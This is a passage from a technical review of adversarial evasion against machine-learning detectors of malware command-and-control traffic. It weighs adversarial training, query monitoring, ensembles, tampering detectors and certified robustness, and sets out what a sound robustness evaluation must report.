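Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a July 2022 research seminar that opened with a talk on an extensive survey of machine-learning practitioners. Such surveys can show whether companies worry about evasion and spend money on preventing it, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens because practitioners can report only the attacks they have noticed. Companies that give these attacks a low priority will have fewer people looking for them, and the resulting lack of reports will seem to justify the low priority.

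A survey of machine-learning practitioners in general also provides little information about C2 detectors. People who investigate intrusions would be better sources, but even they might be unable to tell whether an attacker had used a surrogate.

### Why a surrogate attack might never come to light

Attackers train surrogates on their own computers, where defenders cannot observe the training. The request that reaches the victim's network looks ordinary. If investigators later recover it, they can see that it differs from requests sent by earlier versions of the malware, but the difference might come from a surrogate, a lucky guess or a routine update. To establish that the attacker used a surrogate, they would probably need the attacker's files or a confession.

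Failed evasions are also more likely to be reported than successful ones. The phishing pages with altered logos were found in a system whose other components flagged them. If every component had missed them, the case might never have been reported.

An operator who finds a way past a detector has reason to keep it secret, because the vendor would retrain the model or add a signature if it found out. Vendors also have reasons not to publish weaknesses. The details would help other attackers before customers had the fix, and could put off buyers. Reports from customers' networks may also contain confidential information. A vendor is more likely to publish a weakness when it can also offer reassurance, as Kaspersky did by pointing to its other layers of protection and Unit 42 did by announcing a more robust model.

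Independent tests could avoid some of these problems, but only if they recorded both the classifier's verdict and the full product's response to the same altered traffic. Kaspersky criticises an earlier study of malicious files for averaging its results over many antivirus engines, because the average does not show how leading products performed or whether the machine-learning component caused the failures. Research on C2 detection has a more basic gap. Gardiner and Nagaraja found that some papers discuss resistance to evasion but rarely test it in practice.

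The effort required for surrogate attacks on C2 detectors is a better reason to think they are rare than the lack of known cases. An operator who can hide for months behind a legitimate service has little reason to collect millions of labelled requests and train a neural network. If detectors became good enough to stop these simpler disguises, surrogate attacks would become more worthwhile, and attackers' past behaviour would be a poor guide to what they would do next.

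## Defences and how well they have been tested

Vendors can prepare for a surrogate attack before one is documented, usually by training the detector on altered malicious traffic. In tests, detectors trained this way have missed as few as 0.1% of altered samples, but most of these tests used the same kinds of alteration as the training. When Novo and Morla ran a new attack on one such detector, it missed 99.5% of the altered flows.

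### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights, θ, to reduce a loss L, which measures how far the detector's output for a sample x is from the correct label y. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker alters the sample first. With A(x) again standing for the permitted altered versions of x, the weights should solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(F_θ(x′), y) ]

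The inner maximum is the worst the attacker can do to one sample. The outer minimum makes this worst case as harmless as possible across the training data. For a benign request, A(x) can contain only x, since nobody is trying to disguise the request.

The formula offers no protection against alterations outside A(x), and training against one set of alterations can weaken a detector against another. For example, a detector might compute the score 3a + b and flag anything that reaches 10, like the surrogate in the earlier toy example. The original malicious input, with a = 4 and b = 4, scores 16, but an operator can evade detection by lowering a to 0, which reduces the score to 4. Retraining on such samples teaches the detector to ignore a, and its score might become 4b, which stays at 16 when only a changes. But if the operator instead leaves a at 4 and lowers b to 2, the input now scores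 8 and passes, whereas the first detector would have given it 14 and flagged it.

In research on network traffic, A(x) is often a box in which each feature can change independently by up to a fixed amount. Such a box includes impossible flows and excludes some large but workable changes. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) use one in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* and say, incorrectly, that it keeps the traffic valid. Their detector reached 95.01% accuracy on unaltered flows, but this is weak evidence of how well it detects malware, because the flows came from UNSW-NB15, one of the flawed datasets described earlier.

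Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers run an attack method on each sample and train the detector on the altered samples it finds. If the method misses the worst alteration, the detector learns to resist that method but remains vulnerable to a stronger one.

### Novo and Morla's retraining experiment

Novo and Morla trained 13 new versions of their detector for encrypted C2 flows, each on the original training data plus flows altered in one of 13 ways. They then tested every version on all 13 kinds of altered flow. No version missed more than 1.6% of the kind it had been trained on. The table shows the share of malicious flows missed for four of the kinds. In the first three, features could only increase.

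| Alterations used in training | One feature altered | Five features altered | 27 features altered | All 86 features altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 58.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| One feature | 1.6% | 11.6% | 70.1% | 95.2% |
| Five features | 3.3% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| 27 features | 28.5% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 87.2% |
| All 86 features | 36.1% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 0.1% |

In some cases, retraining weakened the detector, as in the toy example. When the attack raised one subset of the 27 features, the original detector missed 86.1% of the flows, and the version retrained on five-feature alterations missed 96.9%.

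The detector in the bottom row, trained on changes to all 86 features, missed 36.1% of single-feature changes, slightly more than the original detector. This looks paradoxical because changing one feature and leaving the other 85 alone is also a permitted change to all 86. A detector that had solved the formula for the larger set would therefore resist single-feature changes too. The likely reason for the result is that training included only one altered version of each flow, in which many features moved by the full permitted amount at once. The detector could therefore learn to recognise altered flows by their odd values in features that normally hardly vary, which would not help it with malware that changes a single feature.

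Detection of unaltered traffic also got worse, though only slightly according to Novo and Morla. Accuracy fell from 95% but stayed above 91%, precision fell from 92.7% to 86% at worst, and the share of malicious flows missed rose from 2.7% to 6% at worst. But a precision of 86% on their balanced data implies that the detector wrongly flags about 15% of normal flows, twice the original 7.3%. On a real network, this would double an already unmanageable number of false alarms.

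#### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

An attacker can also attack the retrained detector. Novo and Morla simulated five rounds of attack and retraining, allowing changes to all 86 features, and compared three ways of choosing the training data. When they kept only the benign flows and the latest altered ones, from the second round on the detector missed at least 99.8% of the unaltered malicious flows. When they also kept the original malicious flows, it still detected those but no longer detected some of the earlier alterations. The fifth-round detector missed 55.3% of the flows altered in the second round.

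Keeping the altered flows from every round worked best.

| Round | Unaltered malicious flows missed | Altered flows from training rounds missed | Freshly altered flows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 4.8% | At most 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 8.3% | At most 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.1% | At most 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | At most 0.1% | Not tested |

After the first round, almost every fresh attack succeeded, although a test on old samples would have suggested near-perfect protection. By the third round, fresh attacks were failing too, but this may be due to a weakness in the attack method. The third-round detector missed 8.3% of unaltered flows and only 0.5% of freshly altered ones, so the attack did worse than no attack at all. Because an attacker can always leave flows unaltered, the true worst-case miss rate was at least 8.3%. The method takes a single step in the direction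 that looks most promising, and a network can learn to make that direction misleading. A longer search might have found many more evasions.

This approach enlarges the training set with each round. By the fifth, the set would be three and a half times its original size, with six malicious flows for every normal one. For a set like Unit 42's, each round would add 24 million sessions. The imbalance could make a detector more likely to flag any flow, including normal ones, and Novo and Morla do not report false positives for these rounds. They also did not test any of the retrained detectors on edited packets, so all these results come from feature-space tests.

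Other researchers have reported protection that extends beyond the alterations used in training. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) made several traffic classifiers 52.7% more robust without loss of accuracy, and the gain held against kinds of attacker they had not considered during training. A vendor would still have to test its detector for this broader protection.

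### Unit 42's system for Empire traffic

A vendor can avoid impossible flows by generating its training samples with real attack software. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 did this with PowerShell Empire, a framework released in 2015 for penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in a client's network by attacking it with permission. Criminals also use it. A configuration file controls how Empire's web requests look.

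Unit 42's system makes random changes to known configurations, runs the framework in a test environment and records the traffic between the two ends. A second component measures which lines of the framework's code each changed configuration causes to run, and the system counts the configuration as new if it triggers different code. Once there are enough new configurations, the system retrains a convolutional network on their traffic and the original data, using a loss function that gives extra weight to the generated samples.

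This produces more realistic training samples than altering features does, because real software sent every request and a server received it. But the post does not describe using the detector's mistakes to guide the generator. Random variation covers typical configurations rather than the worst one, which the training formula requires. The novelty check is also indirect, because two configurations can run the same code and still produce requests with different text.

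Unit 42 calls the system extremely effective but gives no detection rate, false positive rate or number of samples. It says that the retrained model is "guaranteed to have a good detection rate" on adversarial samples because the loss function gives them more weight. The extra weight encourages the network to fit the generated samples it has seen, but does not guarantee that it will detect new ones. Novo and Morla's first-round detector fitted its altered samples almost perfectly, then failed against new ones. Unit 42 also claims that effective detection of Empire should work well against similar frameworks. This may be true, but the post reports no test of it.

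According to the post, the "benign" training class consists of C2 traffic from real uses such as penetration tests, rather than ordinary web traffic. This may be a mistake in the description, since Unit 42 also wants to detect penetration testers' default configurations. If the description is accurate, the detector may also produce false positives, because it needs to train on a great deal of ordinary traffic to learn what not to flag.

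### Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble

Alatawi's defence results include rates, and they look excellent. Alatawi trained an ensemble of LightGBM decision-tree models to classify flows as normal, attack or adversarial. According to the paper's abstract, this cut the average attack success rate from 0.41 to 0.03. As explained earlier, 0.56 is the better-supported starting rate, but the reduction is large from either figure.

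The ensemble stopped every altered flow from seven of the eight attack methods but let through 27% of those from the eighth. An attacker who knew this would use the eighth method, so 27% is a better guide than the 3% average to how the ensemble would perform against a determined attacker. For single models, adversarial training lowered the average attack success rate to 25%. It seemed to do harm against one method, which succeeded 39% of the time against the adversarially trained models, compared with 9% against ensembles that had not been trained on any altered flows.

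None of the attacks was adapted to the defence. Alatawi used about 821,000 of the altered flows to train the defences and held back about 205,000 for testing, so the test samples came from the same eight methods, surrogate and settings as the training samples. An attacker who trained a surrogate on the ensemble's classifications, or used another method, would produce different alterations.

The ensemble probably learned to recognise the methods used to alter the traffic. Alatawi trained a second model to identify which method had altered each flow, and it was right 97% of the time, so the methods must leave distinctive marks. A detector can exploit these marks without becoming any better at recognising malware. Alatawi claims only empirical robustness under the tested setting, with no guarantee beyond it. The experiment convincingly shows that a vendor can recognise altered traffic from attack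 tools it already has, but not how the ensemble would fare against an attacker who responds to it.

### Making the detector harder to probe

Query monitoring addresses attackers who experiment on the detector itself. The defender looks for clusters of similar sessions, especially blocked ones, that suggest someone is testing variations. If a monitor alerted an analyst whenever one machine caused ten similar blocked sessions in a day, an attacker who needed 500 attempts would have to spread them over eight weeks to stay below the limit. Monitoring also adds less work for a C2 detector than for a public web service, because analysts should investigate a machine with repeated blocked C2 sessions whether or not anyone is probing the detector.

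Monitoring cannot detect tests that an attacker runs on a private copy of the product or on a surrogate. If the alterations then transfer well to the real detector, the few failures before the first success would not stand out. Monitoring may therefore push attackers towards surrogates, where their success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real detector.

A vendor can easily withhold the detector's scores from attackers, so that they see only its verdicts, and still show the scores to administrators who need them to rank alarms. But this only slows an attack. Liu and colleagues reported high success rates with verdicts alone. In Alatawi's experiment, one attack method used only the surrogate's verdicts, and the flows it produced still evaded the undefended detectors 53% of the time on average.

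A defender can also give the attacker misleading feedback. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, considers attackers who learn from indirect signs such as response times. Their defence monitors these signs for sudden changes and identifies the traffic features that have departed from normal. It then adds random noise to the features before classification, adding more to those that have changed most. They report that this hinders several kinds of attack without reducing accuracy.

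The weakness of this approach is that the detector has to read the same noisy features, so noise strong enough to hide the effect of a change from an attacker can also alter the verdict on a session near the threshold. An attacker can also average out the noise over many attempts, so it slows probing but doesn't prevent it, and works best in combination with monitoring. The method suits numerical features and would need a redesign for HTTP headers, which are text.

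### Combining different models and features

In Alatawi's tests, combining detectors so that an attacker might have to fool several models at once gave about as much protection as an average single detector. The ensembles contained up to nine of the most accurate detectors, including neural networks and several kinds of decision-tree model, all without adversarial training. Altered flows evaded detection 60% of the time when the models took a majority vote, 55% when their probabilities were averaged, and 52% when another model learned how to combine them. The average for single detectors was 56%, and LightGBM alone missed only about 25%. With the two strongest attack methods, evasion of the ensembles reached 98% and 95%.

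The models in these ensembles were all trained on the same flows and features, so they shared many weaknesses. Combining models that use different features is more promising, because changing the text in a request does not affect a model that uses only packet timing. This is most useful when the malware cannot change some of the features and still work.

With a majority vote among five models, an attacker has to fool only three. If any one model can raise an alarm, the attacker has to fool all five, but false alarms increase. In the earlier network of 10 million daily sessions, five models with a false positive rate of 0.01% each could together produce up to 5,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 for one model. To get back to 1,000, the defender would have to raise the thresholds, which would let more malware through.

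### Detecting altered inputs

Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and add a second one to detect signs of tampering. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two such checks to protect an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags anything it reproduces badly as suspicious. The attack they wanted to catch changes only packet timing, so their first check measures how much of the autoencoder's error is in the timing data. The second uses another autoencoder that uses only timing data.

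| Check | Unaltered windows wrongly flagged | Altered windows missed |
|---|---|---|
| Error concentrated in timing | 2 of 39,058 | 111 of 39,058 |
| Separate model of timing | 1 of 1,342 | 19 of 1,342 |

A window is a sequence of 235 packets. For two kinds of traffic from one device, a smart light bulb, the first check caught only 28% and 24% of the altered windows. It missed only 111 of the 39,058 altered windows overall, so at most about 150 of the 39,058 can have come from these two kinds of traffic. The overall detection rate is near-perfect because the test contained so little of this traffic, and it would be much lower on a network with many such devices.

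A greater difficulty is that most of the alteration was lost when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered windows as packet recordings. Recordings store times in whole microseconds, and time has to move forward, so the alteration was undone by rounding and reordering. The original detector's scores then returned almost to their malicious level. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested the first check on the unsaved numbers, which do not correspond to working traffic, and the second on saved packets, most of which the original detector would probably have flagged anyway. Neither test shows how the checks would perform on working traffic that evades the original detector.

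Both checks also depend on the defender knowing which part of the traffic the attack changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about the checks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who changed other fields or optimised against the checks directly might get past them. The traffic consisted of scans and address spoofing on a home network, so the results are weak evidence of how the checks would perform on C2 traffic.

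### Certified robustness

Every defence discussed so far could still fail against a better attack. Certified robustness proves that no alteration up to a stated size can change how the detector classifies a given sample. The standard method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved the first tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

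The defender makes many copies of a sample, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common verdict. Write σ for the strength of the noise and p for the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning verdict. If p is above one half, the verdict stays the same for every alteration of length up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, a p of 0.99 gives a limit of 0.58, and a p of 0.60 gives only 0.06. Intuitively, a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority cannot turn into a minority. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how the attacker searches.

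#### Certificates for traffic features

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied randomized smoothing to language models that classify network flows, adding noise only to features that the sender directly controls. Certified accuracy, the share of samples that the model classifies correctly and certifies up to a given limit, was 55% to 100% on two datasets. The limit covered all changes that move each of the 14 controllable features by up to 5% of its range, which have a Euclidean length of at most 0.05 × √14, or 0.19.

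The models first had to be trained to tolerate noise. Without noisy samples in training, certified accuracy was 14% to 33% in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and 57% in the fourth. On a third dataset, certified accuracy was no higher than 24% even with the standard amount of noisy training. More noisy samples raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other. Using the same kind of noise in training and certification mattered most. Restricting the noise to controllable features made little difference on average, since smoothing a random selection of features, with matching training, came within two percentage points.

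Li estimated p from 200 copies of each sample. Even if all 200 agree, this shows only that p is above about 0.966 at the chosen confidence level, so no certificate at the lowest noise level could extend beyond 0.25 × 1.83, or about 0.46. The typical certificate ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96, depending on the noise. Li's earlier attack experiments included changes six times as large as the 5% covered here, and a certificate would have to extend to at least 1.1 to cover them.

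The choice of features is a further problem for C2 traffic, because Li's certificates treat the server's replies as fixed and so don't cover an operator who changes them. They also don't cover changes that exceed the limit but leave the malware working. Certificates can apply to wrong verdicts too, so if the smoothed detector classifies a malicious flow as benign, a certificate guarantees that it will keep doing so after small changes.

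Li's procedure requires a lot of computation. It runs the model 220 times per flow, including 20 runs on copies used to choose the winning verdict, which amounts to 2.2 billion runs a day in the example network. This might be feasible for a small neural network, but hardly for a language model. The defender could certify a detector on a test set and run it unsmoothed in service, but the guarantee would then not apply to live traffic.

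#### Certificates for packets and text

In *CertTA* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues certify classifiers against combinations of packet padding, delays and inserted dummy packets. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic-analysis models and two datasets. An operator can make all of these changes without touching the malware's code, so a certificate against them is more relevant to what an operator does than one against changes to independent features.

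The closest approach for HTTP headers is smoothing by random deletion, which *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) applies to text and other sequences. This method deletes random parts of the input instead of adding numerical noise, so its guarantee can cover edits to the text. Its usefulness for C2 would depend on how many edits the guarantee covers. Removing the language field from the harmless request shown at the beginning deletes 19 characters, and the team in the 2020 exercise removed several fields. A guarantee for three or four edited characters would be valid but would not cover an attack of that kind.

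As the title of *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences in general, states, certified robustness does not yet imply model security. A certificate establishes only whether an attack exists within its limit. Researchers still have to show that the limit covers what a real operator would do, and that the detector is accurate enough to be worth certifying.

### What a sound robustness test must report

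None of the four empirical tests below provides everything needed to judge a defence.

| Test | Realizable traffic | Attacks adapted to the defence | Altered samples tested | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo and Morla | No | Partly, with a single-step method | About 1,500 per kind | Limits on precision, for one round only |
| Unit 42 | Yes | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Alatawi | No | No | 205,224 | Combined with other errors |
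| Bunzel and Siwakoti | Partly | No | 39,058 and 1,342 | 2 of 39,058 and 1 of 1,342 |

To show that altered traffic is realizable, experimenters have to send it between a client and a server and confirm that the malware's messages still arrive and get a response. They should then recompute the features from the packets sent. Reporting success rates before and after this step shows how much of the attack survives. A defence with a certificate still needs this test, to check that the alterations the certificate covers include the ones that work.

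Experimenters design an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence, after the defender has finished training. They should use several methods, at least one of them stronger than the method used in training, and count a sample as evading detection if any method succeeds. They should also count samples that evade detection unaltered, since a result like Novo and Morla's 0.5% is otherwise easy to misread. Comparing the attack with random changes would show how much its choice of changes contributes.

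The number of evasion attempts tested limits how strong a claim of robustness can be. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Forty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of about 7%, and 300 are needed to get below 1%. Attempts based on the same session are not independent, so an evaluation should also report the number of sessions, infections and malware families, and should keep some families out of the training data.

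The same rule applies to false positives. A tester needs about 30,000 benign sessions without a false alarm to support a claimed rate below 0.01%. Bunzel and Siwakoti reported one false alarm in 1,342 windows, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. If that rate applied to the sessions in the example network, it would mean 30,000 false alarms a day.

Finally, experimenters have to fix the threshold before the attack and compare defences at the same false positive rate. Otherwise a detector can look robust because it flags more of everything. This may have happened in Alatawi's comparison of undefended detectors, where LightGBM missed far fewer altered flows than the random forest. The reported accuracy figures imply that LightGBM wrongly flagged about 6% of normal flows and the random forest about 1% or fewer. Part of LightGBM's advantage might disappear if its threshold were raised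 until its false positive rate matched the random forest's, and the ranking could change at the 0.01% rate that a C2 detector needs.
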